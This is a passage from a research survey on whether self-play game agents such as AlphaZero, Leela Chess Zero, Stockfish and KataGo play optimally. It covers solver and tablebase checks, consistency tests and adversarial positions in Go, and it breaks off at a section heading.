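Kong and colleagues tested agents on Chomp and Connect Four, which is not impartial because each player has their own discs. They used a much larger network than Zhou and Riis did. In Chomp, the search ran 800 simulations per move. Training was short, with 7,000 self-play games for each Chomp agent and 14,000 for each Connect Four agent.

For every combination of game and method, the study trained three agents with different random seeds and collected 60 complete self-play games. It also used random legal moves to reach other positions and had the agents play from there. A solver checked the moves. In Chomp, it checked only moves from positions that the player to move could win, since every move loses in the others.

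| | Right moves in 60 games | Games with no mistake | Right moves in sampled positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Connect Four** | | | |
| Plain AlphaZero | 1,700 of 2,165 (78.5%) | 0 | 33 of 56 (58.9%) |
| With solver labels | 1,828 of 2,153 (84.9%) | 0 | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |
| **Chomp, 9 × 10** | | | |
| Plain AlphaZero | 487 of 800 (60.9%) | 0 | 17 of 34 |
| With three recent boards | 272 of 563 (48.3%) | 0 | 6 of 34 |
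| With solver labels | 1,065 of 1,123 (94.8%) | 34 | 34 of 34 |
| **Chomp, 10 × 11** | | | |
| Plain AlphaZero | 484 of 1,021 (47.4%) | 0 | 14 of 35 |
| With three recent boards | 317 of 685 (46.3%) | 0 | 10 of 35 |
| With solver labels | 793 of 793 (100%) | 60 | 29 of 35 |

Plain AlphaZero was not a champion on either rectangular Chomp bar. In all 60 games on each bar, its first move turned a winning position into a losing one. It usually played well only near the end, when little chocolate remained.

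The evidence that the agent played square bars correctly is two published games, one on the 9 × 9 bar and one on the 10 × 10. The agent played itself in both games, and the opponent shortened an arm of the L by one square on every turn. The 10 × 10 game therefore tested only 10 of the 91 decisions a champion might face.

### What counts as a mistake

The Connect Four figures understate how often the agent kept the value of the position. The solver picks the fastest win and the slowest loss, so Kong and colleagues counted a slower win as a mistake. In this report's terms, a slower win is still optimal, and so is every move in a lost position.

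In one of their published games, the plain agent played both sides, and the solver rejected 8 of the 39 moves. Five of these changed the value of the position, one made a win slower, and two made a loss faster. The solver therefore agreed with 79% of the moves, but 87% kept the value. The first of the five value-changing moves was the opening move, a disc in the second column from the right, which turned the first player's win into a loss.

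A different experiment shows that the agent that makes fewer wrong moves can be the worse player. *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (Raghu, Irpan and colleagues, 2017) studied a game in which an attacker tries to move at least one piece up to level K of a board. On each turn the attacker divides the pieces into two sets. The defender destroys one set, and the pieces in the other move up a level.

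A simple formula tells us who can win. Let n_i be the number of pieces at level i, and define

$$\phi=\sum_{i=0}^{K} n_i\,2^{-(K-i)}.$$

φ is the sum of each piece's chance of reaching the top if the defender chooses at random. The defender can win when φ is less than 1, and otherwise the attacker can. Destroying the set with the larger φ is always a correct move for the defender.

Suppose K is 3 and one set has a single piece at level 2, worth ½, while the other has three pieces at level 0, worth ⅜ together. The defender must destroy the piece at level 2, because it would otherwise reach the top at once. But if one set has a single piece at level 1, worth ¼, and the other has a single piece at level 0, worth ⅛, the defender can destroy either set and still win, so destroying the set worth less breaks the rule without changing the value.

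Raghu and colleagues trained a defender by reinforcement learning, without tree search, and recorded the positions it met. They then trained a second network of the same design on those positions, labelled with the correct answers. The second network chose the right set more often, but the reinforcement learning agent won more games. It made fewer of the mistakes that turn a forced win into a forced loss, especially on boards with many levels.

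The defender also did worse against a weaker attacker. Raghu and colleagues trained it against an attacker that always played correctly, starting from positions that the defender could win, and then tested it against one that divided the pieces unevenly. An agent may thus do well against a perfect opponent and still not be a champion, because a champion must also cope with positions that a perfect opponent never leads to.

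### Training with the solver's answers

Kong and colleagues next tried to fix the agents by adding a term to the training loss that rewards the policy network for giving high probability to the solver's best moves. They left everything else unchanged, including the search and the value targets. This method only works for games that can already be solved, but it helps locate the problem. The agents improved a lot on Chomp, so the same network could play much better when it had better information to learn from. They improved less on Connect Four, where the first mismatch with the solver came at about the sixth move instead of the second, and all 60 games still contained mismatches.

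On the 10 × 11 Chomp bar, the agents with solver labels played perfectly in all 60 games but made mistakes in 6 of the 35 sampled positions. Chance can't explain this difference. It fits the pattern of a champion that is not an expert. Kong and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that the agents may be unreliable in positions that perfect play never reaches. The six errors show that at least one of the three agents is not an expert.

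On the 9 × 10 bar, the agents made a mistake in 26 of the 60 games but got all 34 sampled positions right. This is not good evidence that they play unusual positions better than ordinary ones, because a perfect game requires about 19 correct decisions in a row, while a sampled position requires only one. The agents chose the right move 94.8% of the time in games, and an agent with that accuracy would get all 34 sampled positions right about one time in six. At least one of the three agents is also not a champion, since the first mistake in each of the 26 games gave up a win.

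The samples are small, so a score of 29 out of 35 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 67% to 92%. The positions come from random play, so the figures are weak evidence about any particular kind of position. The 60 games also come from only three trained agents.

Even the 60 perfect games don't prove that the 10 × 11 agents are champions. The same agent played both sides in each game, so the first player faced only the replies that agent chose. The games contained 793 decisions for the first player, of which 60 were the same opening move, so they tested at most 734 different positions. The bar has 352,716 possible shapes, counting the empty one. A computer could settle the question by checking an agent against every reply the opponent might make, but Kong and colleagues did not report such a test.

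Kong and colleagues also gave some Chomp agents the three most recent boards instead of only the current one, as Riis had suggested for Nim. The extra boards didn't help on either bar, and the agents did worse on the 9 × 10 bar. They point out that a move in Nim changes one heap, so two successive boards differ in a simple way. A move in Chomp can remove a large block and change which later moves are possible across the board. The result therefore doesn't contradict Riis's work on Nim.

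### Lost positions that the loser later won

The published Connect Four game also shows how self-play produces wrong labels. After the bad opening, the first player faced five positions that the solver scored as lost. The second player failed to keep the advantage, and the first player won. Training on this game would label all five as wins.

Kong and colleagues found that, with plain AlphaZero, the player to move went on to win from 117 of the 814 lost positions in the Connect Four games, or 14.4%. The rates on the Chomp bars were lower, at 3.1% and 4.3%. Agents that can't open correctly might be expected to produce more wrong labels, but most of the lost positions in their games probably arose late, when the agents were playing well enough to beat an opponent in a lost position.

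With solver labels, the rate fell to zero on the 10 × 11 bar, where the first player never made a mistake. It rose to 17.4% in Connect Four and 14.0% on the 9 × 10 bar, although the agents were making better moves in both cases.

A single late mistake can cause many positions to be mislabelled, which explains the 9 × 10 result. In the 26 imperfect games, the first player's first mistake came at about the thirteenth move, after the second player had already faced six lost positions. If the second player went on to win, all six would be mislabelled, giving 156 cases across the 26 games. Kong and colleagues found 149. Early mistakes, like those of the plain agents, leave fewer earlier lost positions to be mislabelled. The rate therefore measures how trustworthy the game results are as training labels, and a better player can have a higher rate.

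### Wrong networks behind correct moves

An agent can also choose the right move while its value network is badly wrong about the position. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, found this in tic-tac-toe, where they could check the value network on every legal position. They trained AlphaZero on 500,000 games, and it soon learned to draw against a perfect opponent, as correct play should.

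The value network's error is the square of the difference between its estimate and the true value. An error of 4 means the network was certain of a win in a lost position, or the reverse. Errors exceeded 3 in about 4% of positions and were largest in positions that rarely or never came up in training. The average error on unfamiliar positions was 1.44, while a network that always predicted a draw would never have an error above 1.

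In some of these positions, the policy network chose a winning move while the value network predicted a loss. Nothing in AlphaZero's training loss requires the two to agree. When Grupen and colleagues started training games from random legal positions instead of the empty board, almost all the large value errors disappeared. So the network could learn the right values but had lacked practice in those positions.

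The researchers couldn't check every position in Connect Four, so they searched for positions that a trained agent misjudged. They made the agent play 100,000 games against itself, always choosing the move its search ranked lowest. They then checked positions near the end of these games, where a solver can quickly find the true value. The value network was badly wrong, with an error above 1, in 52,768 different positions. This count can't be used as a failure rate, because the method deliberately looks for positions that good players avoid.

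Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, measured how an agent's errors depend on how often a position occurs. They ranked the Connect Four positions in their agents' games by frequency, which roughly followed Zipf's law, under which the thousandth most common position arises about a thousandth as often as the most common one. They then compared the value networks' evaluations with a solver's and found that the average error was larger for rarer positions. Larger networks had smaller errors but showed the same pattern.

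The networks' higher error rate on rare positions is surprising, because those positions were easier to solve. They tend to come later in the game, when fewer continuations remain, and the solver needed far less computing time for them than for common ones. The networks' errors followed how often a position came up in training, as we would expect from the weights in the training loss, rather than how hard it was to solve.

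Large value errors late in the game needn't lead to bad moves, because with few moves left the search often reaches finished games and can use their actual results instead of the network's estimates. This helps explain why Kong and colleagues' plain Chomp agents failed on the first move but played well at the end.

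## What do chess and shogi agents miss?

In a game as small as Connect Four, a solver can check an agent's moves in almost any position. Nobody has such a solver for chess, but researchers have solved the endings with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Endgame tablebases store the value of each of these positions and the moves that keep it. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free seven-piece tablebase, according to revoof's announcement on the chess site Lichess, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*.

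Most of the published tests use Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source program that learns chess in much the same way as AlphaZero. Volunteers wrote it because DeepMind never released AlphaZero's code, and they donate the computing time for its self-play games.

### Leela against the tablebases

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) had Leela choose a move in every position of nine endings with three or four pieces, except positions where no mistake is possible because every legal move leads to the same result. They judged each move by the expert's standard, counting it as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. A slow win was therefore as good as a fast one.

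*On the Road to Perfection?* tested a strong network from 2021, first without search and then with searches of 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations. Haque's longer master's thesis of the same title (2021) counted the mistakes made with the longer searches and added a random sample of positions from a five-piece ending.

| Ending | Positions | Mistakes, network alone | With 400 simulations | With 1,600 simulations |
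|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three pieces (pawn, queen or rook against a bare king) | 54,031 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |
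| Queen and rook against queen (sample) | 830,716 | about 15,400 | about 710 | about 230 |

The thesis gives percentages for the five-piece ending, and the last row converts them to counts.

Across all the four-piece endings, the network alone made a mistake in about one position in 430. The rate fell to one in 29,000 with 400 simulations and to one in 232,000 with 1,600, twice as many as Leela uses in self-play. Leela still made 89 mistakes in 20.6 million positions with 1,600 simulations, so it is not an expert at this search budget, but it is very close in these endings.

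Training mattered even more than search. Haque also tested an early network that had received only 60 training updates. With 1,600 simulations, it made about 80,000 mistakes in the four-piece endings, compared with about 48,000 for the strong network without search.

With 1,600 simulations, Leela's error rate on the five-piece ending was over 60 times its rate for four pieces. Haque concluded that performance gets worse as pieces are added. That seems likely, but the five-piece sample comes from a single ending known to be difficult, so it can't show how much of the increase comes from the number of pieces.

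Haque and colleagues also sorted the positions by how far away the result was. They measured this as the number of moves by both sides to the fastest mate for won positions, and to the longest mate that could follow a losing move for drawn ones. The network alone made more mistakes at distances that few positions share, even short ones. If positions that are rare in the tablebase are also rare in self-play, this agrees with what Neumann and Gros found in Connect Four. But Haque and colleagues didn't count the positions in Leela's training games, which they list as future work.

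In queen against rook, a search of 400 simulations corrected every mistake in positions close to the result, no matter how unreliable the network was there. The remaining mistakes were all in positions where the result was too far away for the search to reach.

### When searching longer makes the move worse

Search sometimes replaces a right move with a wrong one. In one of Haque and colleagues' examples, each side has a king and one pawn, and White can win by pushing the pawn two squares. Without search, Leela's network chose this move, giving it a probability of 35.6%, compared with 34.8% for a king move that only draws. With 400, 800 or 1,600 search simulations, Leela played the king move.

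The cause was the value network, which rated the early positions of the winning line as close to a draw. Later in this line, both pawns become queens, and White gives a check that wins Black's new queen. The network rated these later positions as almost certain wins for White, but the search needed about 2,200 simulations to reach them. With 2,700 or more simulations, Leela pushed the pawn.

In another example, White has a pawn one step from promotion and is in check from a black rook. Two king moves win. The network's top choice was a third, which draws, and the search also chose it until about 12,000 simulations. In the five-piece sample, Haque found a position where Leela chose correctly for the first 36 simulations, then wrongly until simulation 80,187.

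Longer searches eventually corrected the mistakes on which Haque and colleagues tried them. In practice, Leela doesn't need a longer search when its users provide a tablebase, because it can look up the answers there.

These tests also check only one move per position. Leela could keep a win with every move without getting closer to mate, and its opponent could claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Haque and colleagues leave open how often this would happen. Winning an ending against every defence can also be much harder than winning it against one opponent. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) shows this for networks whose weights are programmed directly instead of learned through self-play. Playing king and queen against king, one such network could force mate against every defence from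 29% of positions, and it mated a single defender that used search from 54%.

### A second test, with Stockfish

In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) ran a similar test on newer versions of both programs. Stockfish chooses moves with alpha-beta search, which searches possible continuations to increasing depth and skips those that can't affect its choice. Since version 12, it has also used a small neural network to evaluate positions.

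Sadmine and colleagues compared Stockfish and Leela on 17 endings with three to five pieces. Without search, Stockfish chose a wrong move in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela did so in 1.32% and 1.07%. Leela did better in most of the four-piece endings and Stockfish in most of the five-piece ones. In four endings where the programs had differed most, searching up to 400 nodes (positions examined) removed most of both programs' mistakes.

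Some of the mistakes would surprise a human player, because people rarely miss the chance to take an opponent's last pawn. In the ending of queen and rook against a single pawn, Stockfish's network went wrong in 2,388 won positions, and White was attacking the pawn in 87% of them.

The newer study doesn't show whether Leela had improved since 2021, because it tested Leela far below full strength. Sadmine and colleagues set both programs to an Elo rating of about 2,850 to make the comparison fair, whereas Zhou and Riis give a rating of 3,555 for Stockfish 14 in August 2021. This is probably why Leela did worse than in Haque and colleagues' test. In queen against queen, its network erred in about 1% of positions, compared with 0.15% in the earlier test. It also made 173 mistakes with a queen against a bare king, where the earlier network had made none.

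### Plaskett's Puzzle

Tablebases don't cover boards with more pieces, so researchers turn to positions that human analysts have solved. A famous one is Plaskett's Puzzle, composed by Gijs van Breukelen. James Plaskett, an English grandmaster, showed it to the players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987, and only Mikhail Tal solved it. White is behind on material but can force mate in 15 moves. The solution includes a knight sacrifice on the third move and pawns that promote to pieces weaker than a queen.

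In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) gave both programs a corrected version of the position, because Black could escape the mate in the original. Leela did not find the win after examining 60 million positions. It gave White's winning first move, a knight check, less than a 5% chance of winning the game.

Leela's search had concentrated on the wrong move, a knight capture. The policy network gave the capture a probability of 15.8% and the winning check 7.4%. By the end, 92.5% of the positions examined came after the capture and only 7.4%, or about 4.4 million, after the check. The sacrifice scores badly until the search finds the whole mating sequence, so no earlier result led Leela to search it further.

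Maharaj and colleagues then played the first move for Leela, which found the mate after searching another 5.5 million positions. So Leela could solve most of the puzzle, and its main difficulty was that it searched the first move too little.

Stockfish 14 solved the corrected puzzle in about 24 minutes on an ordinary processor. It too was slow to search the winning move. After more than a minute on the original version, it still preferred Black, and the winning move was not among its top five. Stockfish searches moves that look unpromising less deeply, and a sacrifice by the side already behind looks very unpromising. Once past the first move, it needed to examine about 500 million positions to find the mate, roughly 90 times as many as Leela. This comparison is only rough, because Stockfish examines positions much faster and the two programs run best on different kinds of hardware.

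### A missed mate and a game of Nim played with pawns

Plaskett's Puzzle is difficult by design, but Zhou and Riis also describe a miss in a position from an actual game between Leela and Stockfish 12. White could force checkmate in five moves, but Leela had not found it after searching more than a million nodes. Zhou and Riis expect that a conventional alpha-beta search would find it almost at once.

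They call this a blind spot and attribute it to the policy network, which gave its highest probability, 35.9%, to a different move, a check. But the policy network ranked the correct first move second, at 16.5%, and the value network rated the two moves almost equally. With those numbers, a million-node search would normally visit the correct move many times. The more serious error probably came later in the line, at one of White's next four moves or in the evaluation of the resulting positions.

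Zhou and Riis also built a chess position that works like Nim. On one side of the board, whoever has to move first loses. On the other side, the players can make a few spare pawn moves, which correspond to taking one or two counters at a time from heaps of 3 and 2. White wins by advancing a pawn one square, which is equivalent to taking one counter from the heap of 3 and leaves two equal heaps.

Leela's policy network gave this move a probability of 20.7% and a losing pawn move 50.4%. But the value network estimated White's chances at 90% after the right move and below 20% after each of the other three moves that Zhou and Riis list. The search found the right move after only a few nodes.

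Zhou and Riis conclude that Leela generally struggles with positions that depend on parity, including zugzwang, where a player would be better off not having to move. The pawn position is weak support for this, because it is equivalent to a tiny game of Nim with heaps of 3 and 2, and only one of the two networks got it wrong. It does show why the same flaw can do less damage in chess than in seven-heap Nim. The value network could correct the policy network in this chess position, but neither network gave useful guidance on the large Nim board.

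### Equivalent positions with different evaluations

Researchers can also find errors in positions whose value nobody knows. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, turning the board by 90 degrees doesn't change the position's value, so the program's evaluation should stay the same. If the evaluation changes a lot, the program must be wrong about at least one of the two boards.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) applied this idea to Leela with searches of 400 nodes. Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The researchers rotated and reflected boards, and swapped the two players' positions and colours. They also compared evaluations before and after a move that should make no difference because it was either the only legal move or the one Leela recommended as best.

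| What should leave the evaluation unchanged | Positions | Differs by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the players | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

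Small differences in an estimate matter little, since they may not change which move is best. Large differences were rare but sometimes serious. In one position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and estimated Black's winning chances at 68%. After the move, its estimate fell to zero because the move let White force mate.

That example is a real blunder, but most of the inconsistencies don't show that the program would choose a wrong move. A program can misjudge a position badly and still rank the moves correctly, as Grupen and colleagues' tic-tac-toe agent often did. The checks can also miss errors, because a program that is wrong in the same way about both boards will pass.

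The boards without pawns had the highest rate of large differences. Fluri and colleagues generated these boards at random, while the positions for the other checks came from the middle of master games. The higher rate fits the idea that Leela is less reliable in unfamiliar positions. But the comparison is imperfect, because the researchers applied seven transformations to each board without pawns and recorded the largest difference.

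More search helped, but with diminishing returns. The evaluation changed by more than 0.25 after Leela's recommended move in 11.2% of positions with no search, 0.2% with 400 nodes and 0.03% with 3,200 nodes.

Fluri and colleagues then searched deliberately for bad cases. They started with random boards, kept those with the largest inconsistencies, and altered and recombined them over many generations. With 1,600 nodes per evaluation, this search found differences above 0.75 in 0.08% to 0.2% of the boards it tried, compared with 0.01% of random boards. So a low error rate on random positions is a poor guide to what a deliberate search will find. Still, finding a bad position is easier than exploiting it, because an opponent would have to steer a real game to that position.

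Stockfish 15.1 was also inconsistent. When it used its neural network and enough search to match Leela's playing strength, its evaluations differed by more than 0.5 in about 1% to 2% of positions, depending on the check. These rates are higher than Leela's, but Fluri and colleagues warn against comparing them. Stockfish reports a win as certain once its winning chances are high enough, while Leela does so only when it has found a forced mate, which makes Stockfish's differences look larger.

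### A team of AlphaZero players

Different players may have different weaknesses, so a team might solve positions that a single agent cannot. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) tested this at Google DeepMind by training ten AlphaZero players that share one network, with an extra input specifying which player the network should act as. During training, nine players received a bonus for placing their pieces differently from their most similar teammate, while the tenth was rewarded only for the game's result.

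For each puzzle, every player ran its own search, and a fixed rule chose one player's answer by comparing their estimates. The researchers also counted how often at least one player was right. No team could reach that score without knowing the solutions, but it shows how much a better rule could raise the team's score.

The puzzles came from five collections. Stockfish could solve almost all the puzzles in two large ones. The other three were harder: about 200 positions that computer chess enthusiasts had collected on the Talkchess forum, 15 "Challenge" puzzles that mostly require several correct moves in a row, and 53 "Penrose" positions. The last set is named after the physicist Roger Penrose, who proposed a position where one side has far more material but can't break through the other's defence, which chess players call a fortress.

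The table gives the solve rates on the harder sets. The AlphaZero players used 100 million simulations per search, and Stockfish had 20 minutes per move.

| | Talkchess | Challenge | Penrose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 73.9% | 46.7% | 32.2% |
| Stockfish 15 | 87.6% | 51.3% | 56.6% |
| Plain AlphaZero | 66.0% | 30.0% | 45.3% |
| Team, chosen answer | 77.6% | 42.2% | 49.7% |
| Team, at least one player right | 84.2% | 53.3% | 54.7% |

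The team beat plain AlphaZero on all three sets, but it ran ten searches for each puzzle instead of one. In a smaller experiment, Zahavy and colleagues gave their best single player the same number of attempts as the team. The team still solved more puzzles, so the differences between the players did help. Yet even with ten players and a billion simulations in total, the team left about half of the Challenge puzzles unsolved.

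The Penrose scores must be interpreted differently, because these puzzles test how an agent evaluates a position, not which move it chooses. In one puzzle, White has only two legal moves, and both lead to a draw. AlphaZero's value network wrongly evaluated the position as winning for White. No player could choose a wrong move there, so an expert, by this report's definition, could fail the puzzle.

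### Why the puzzles are hard

Zahavy and colleagues suspected that AlphaZero failed because it had never encountered anything like these positions in self-play. To test this, they trained a smaller version that began half of its games from the puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions. Its solve rate rose from 12% to 76% on the Challenge set and from 4% to 96% on the Penrose set. The network and search could therefore handle most of these positions after training on them.

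The exact size of the Penrose improvement is uncertain because elsewhere in the paper, the smaller version scores 41% on that set without special training. The researchers mention two tolerances for counting an estimate as correct, which may explain the gap.

Training on some fortresses did not teach the agent to solve fortresses in general. When Zahavy and colleagues trained it on a random two-thirds of the Penrose set, it solved 88% of the remaining positions, which included close variations of those it had practised. When they instead held back one of Penrose's two original positions and all its variations, it solved only 12% of the held-back positions.

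Part of the difficulty with fortresses comes from the fifty-move rule. A program has to recognise that a player who is far ahead will never make progress, and the draw that proves this may be a hundred moves away, counting both sides' moves. Zahavy and colleagues added training positions where the count towards a draw had already begun, and the agent then solved every Penrose position. Dietrich Kappe had used a similar method for Ender, a network for Leela trained only on endgames. In the forum thread *Leela endgame training?*, Kappe reports giving a tenth of the starting positions a random count. The network's evaluations of drawn endings then fell from about 2.5 to about 0.2, where zero is an even position.

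### Odds games

In an odds game, the stronger player begins without one of their pieces. On its blog, the Leela Chess Zero project announced matches in which Leela would play without a knight against grandmasters Awonder Liang, in December 2024, and Joel Benjamin, in January 2025. The project also launched a Lichess account that plays anyone at piece odds.

The starting position of a knight-odds game can arise in ordinary chess, but only through foolish play. White brings out the queen's knight and moves it to d5, where Black's king's knight takes it. Black's knight then goes home in two moves while White's other knight goes out and back. It is now White's move, and every piece is on its original square except the missing knight. An expert must therefore know how to play this position, even though a champion would not throw away a knight to reach it.

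Odds games are nevertheless weak evidence of expertise. A program that plays a grandmaster without one of its knights very probably starts in a lost position, where every move is optimal. An expert could give up its second knight on the next move and still meet the definition. To win at odds, a program must choose the moves that its particular opponent is most likely to answer badly. That is a different skill, closer to what Gévay and Danner built into their program for Nine Men's Morris.

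### How much have engines improved?

Stockfish has become far stronger as a match player. *PAWN* (2026), a study of how much chess pieces are worth, gives the original version an estimated Elo rating of 2,747 and Stockfish 18 a rating of 3,692. By the Elo formula, the original would score less than half a point in 100 games against Stockfish 18.

Zahavy and colleagues' comparison of Stockfish 8 and Stockfish 15 gives some direct evidence of whether the newer version has lost its old blind spots, which ratings don't show. Stockfish 15 solved more of the puzzles in every set. Among the three harder sets, it improved most on the Penrose positions, from 32% to 57%, and least on the Challenge puzzles, from 47% to 51%. There were only 15 Challenge puzzles, so that second gain is too small to mean much. Crystal, a version of Stockfish with special code for recognising fortresses, scored slightly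 higher than Stockfish 15 on both sets but still failed on about four in ten Penrose positions.

Many of the test positions almost never occur in play. Enthusiasts collected the puzzles because they fool computers, so the solve rates exaggerate how often a program goes wrong in a normal game. The tablebase tests count every legal position equally, including endings that no sensible player would enter. These are good reasons not to worry much about the programs' match strength, but they don't refute the claim that the programs are not experts.

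Some of these failures involve positions from real games. The missed mate in five came from a game between two of the strongest programs of the time, and Leela's losing rook move came in a position that human masters had reached.

These examples don't show whether a current chess program is a champion. A program that misses a win in a composed study may still be unbeatable from the normal starting position, and even the missed mate in five might have lost only half a point if the game was otherwise a draw.

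### Shogi

The best-known result for a self-taught shogi agent is AlphaZero's 2017 match against Elmo, that year's computer shogi champion. Silver and colleagues report a score of 91%, which corresponds to a lead of about 400 Elo points, four times AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish that year. The score is strong evidence of match strength, but it doesn't identify the positions where either program went wrong.

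The tablebase tests used on chess agents have no direct counterpart in shogi, so testing a shogi agent position by position requires different methods. In chess, captures gradually reduce the game to endings small enough to solve. In shogi, a player who captures a piece can later drop it back on the board as their own, so captures don't shrink the game in this way.

Composed mating problems are a more natural test. The attacker must give check on every move, which limits the defender's replies enough for a specialised program to confirm the solution, even when the mate is very long. An agent that spreads its search thinly, as Leela did in Plaskett's Puzzle, might do badly on such problems, but the constant checks could also make them easier to search. A king that has advanced into the enemy camp is hard to mate, and players may have to decide the game by counting pieces, so in these positions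 an agent must judge a kind of result that chess doesn't have. We can't tell from Leela's record in chess how a shogi agent would handle either kind of position.

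## What do Go agents miss?

Go has no counterpart to the chess tablebases because a Go board fills up during play rather than emptying. Researchers have instead altered positions from real games and checked whether an agent still finds a good move, which tests expert play. They have also trained opponents to beat an agent from the empty board, which tests whether the agent is a champion.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19 × 19 grid, and either may pass. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling the last empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. The game ends when both players pass in a row. Each player scores points for the area they control, White gets a few extra points for moving second, and the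 player with the higher score wins.

Most of the tests concern KataGo, an open-source program that learns from self-play, much as AlphaZero did. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers began attacking it in 2022.

### Stones that should make no difference

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took positions from 99 recorded games, some between people and some involving versions of AlphaGo. To each position they added one or two stones that a sensible player would ignore, such as a stone in an area that one side already controlled. They kept the same player to move and checked whether the agent still chose a sound move.

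To decide whether a stone mattered, they used KataGo with 800 simulations per move as a judge. Let V(s) be the judge's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the chance that the player to move wins from position s, and let s′ be the altered position. The two positions counted as equivalent if

$$|V(s)-V(s')|\le 0.1.$$

When Lan and colleagues added two stones, one black and one white, each stone also had to meet this condition when added alone. The judge could also be wrong about an altered board, so they had it also evaluate the move it had preferred on the original board and kept the higher of the two estimates.

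The researchers counted a mistake on an altered board if the agent had played soundly on the original board and its original move was still good, but its new move lowered its winning chances by at least 0.5. In one example, Black can capture many white stones by playing at the bottom edge. After the researchers added two irrelevant stones elsewhere, KataGo with 50 simulations saved four black stones instead and let the white ones live.

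Without search, the policy networks of KataGo and three other programs (Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI) each made such a mistake in 92% to 97% of the games. KataGo beats Leela Zero in more than 99% of games when both use 800 simulations, and its policy network was the hardest of the four to mislead. But its value network was easier to mislead than Leela Zero's. Lan and colleagues could push KataGo's estimate at least 0.7 away from the judge's in 94% of games, compared with 84% for Leela Zero.

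They also tested KataGo with search, on 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Wrong move after adding one stone | Wrong move after adding up to two | Wrong estimate after adding up to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% | 58% |

These are percentages of games, and a game counted if it had even one bad position. The 99 games had an average of about 600,000 altered boards each. With 50 simulations, the researchers used about 90,000 KataGo evaluations per game to look for a wrong move, and they found none in 6 of the 19 games. KataGo therefore handled the great majority of altered boards correctly even with so little search.

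The judge does not solve positions exactly, so Lan and colleagues asked three amateur players, the strongest ranked fifth dan, to check 100 randomly chosen examples. The players quickly agreed that the added stones were irrelevant in 90 of them, and agreed about the other ten after longer discussion. They could confirm every mistake by a network playing without search, but only 70% of the mistakes by agents that used search. The other 30% may still be mistakes, since the judge is far stronger than the players who checked it, but the evidence is weaker.

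The order of the moves was part of the cause. KataGo's network receives the most recent moves as well as the board, and the added stones replaced the latest moves in that input. Lan and colleagues averaged the network's outputs for the same board with the original move history and with a reordered one. One-stone attacks then succeeded in 58% of games instead of 84%, and two-stone attacks in 89% instead of 100%.

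*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) objects that these positions are unrealistic, because the history implies that KataGo has just chosen a pointless move. It adds that an attacker who could pick KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. This is a good reason not to call the method an attack, but it doesn't matter for expert play. Both players can legally waste a move, so the altered positions are reachable and an expert must play them correctly. KataGo with up to 50 simulations is not an expert, but the test provides little evidence about KataGo with the thousands of simulations that its users often allow.

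Lan and colleagues found similar mistakes in NoGo, a relative of Go in which captures are illegal. They compared a trained network with an older kind of search program, which the network had beaten in all 1,000 of their games. In half of the 20 games they tested, the network made a serious mistake on at least one altered board that the weaker program could identify.

### Winning by a pass

Wang and colleagues kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program, the adversary, in games against it. Like an ordinary opponent, the adversary could only place stones or pass. Its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, much as Timbers and colleagues' exploiter did. It began with random settings, and as the adversary improved, it faced stronger versions of KataGo.

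The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. Its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. The adversary took one corner of the board and scattered stones through the rest, where KataGo could have captured them all. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the scattered stones still on the board.

The two programs played under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a scoring system for computer Go. These rules count every stone left on the board as alive and give no points for an empty area that touches both players' stones. The adversary scored its corner, and its scattered stones kept KataGo from scoring most of the territory it had surrounded.

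Lan and colleagues objected that KataGo would have won under the usual human way of counting. But as Wang and colleagues point out, KataGo had trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules and was set to use them, so its pass was a real mistake under those rules. The same objection and reply apply to the passing exploit that Timbers and colleagues found.

The exploit was easy to prevent. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, this adversary lost all 1,000 of its games. A little search also helped KataGo. With KataGo using 8 visits per move (a visit is roughly one simulation), the adversary won 15% of games, though it won 88% when it simulated KataGo's search exactly.

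### Capturing a ring

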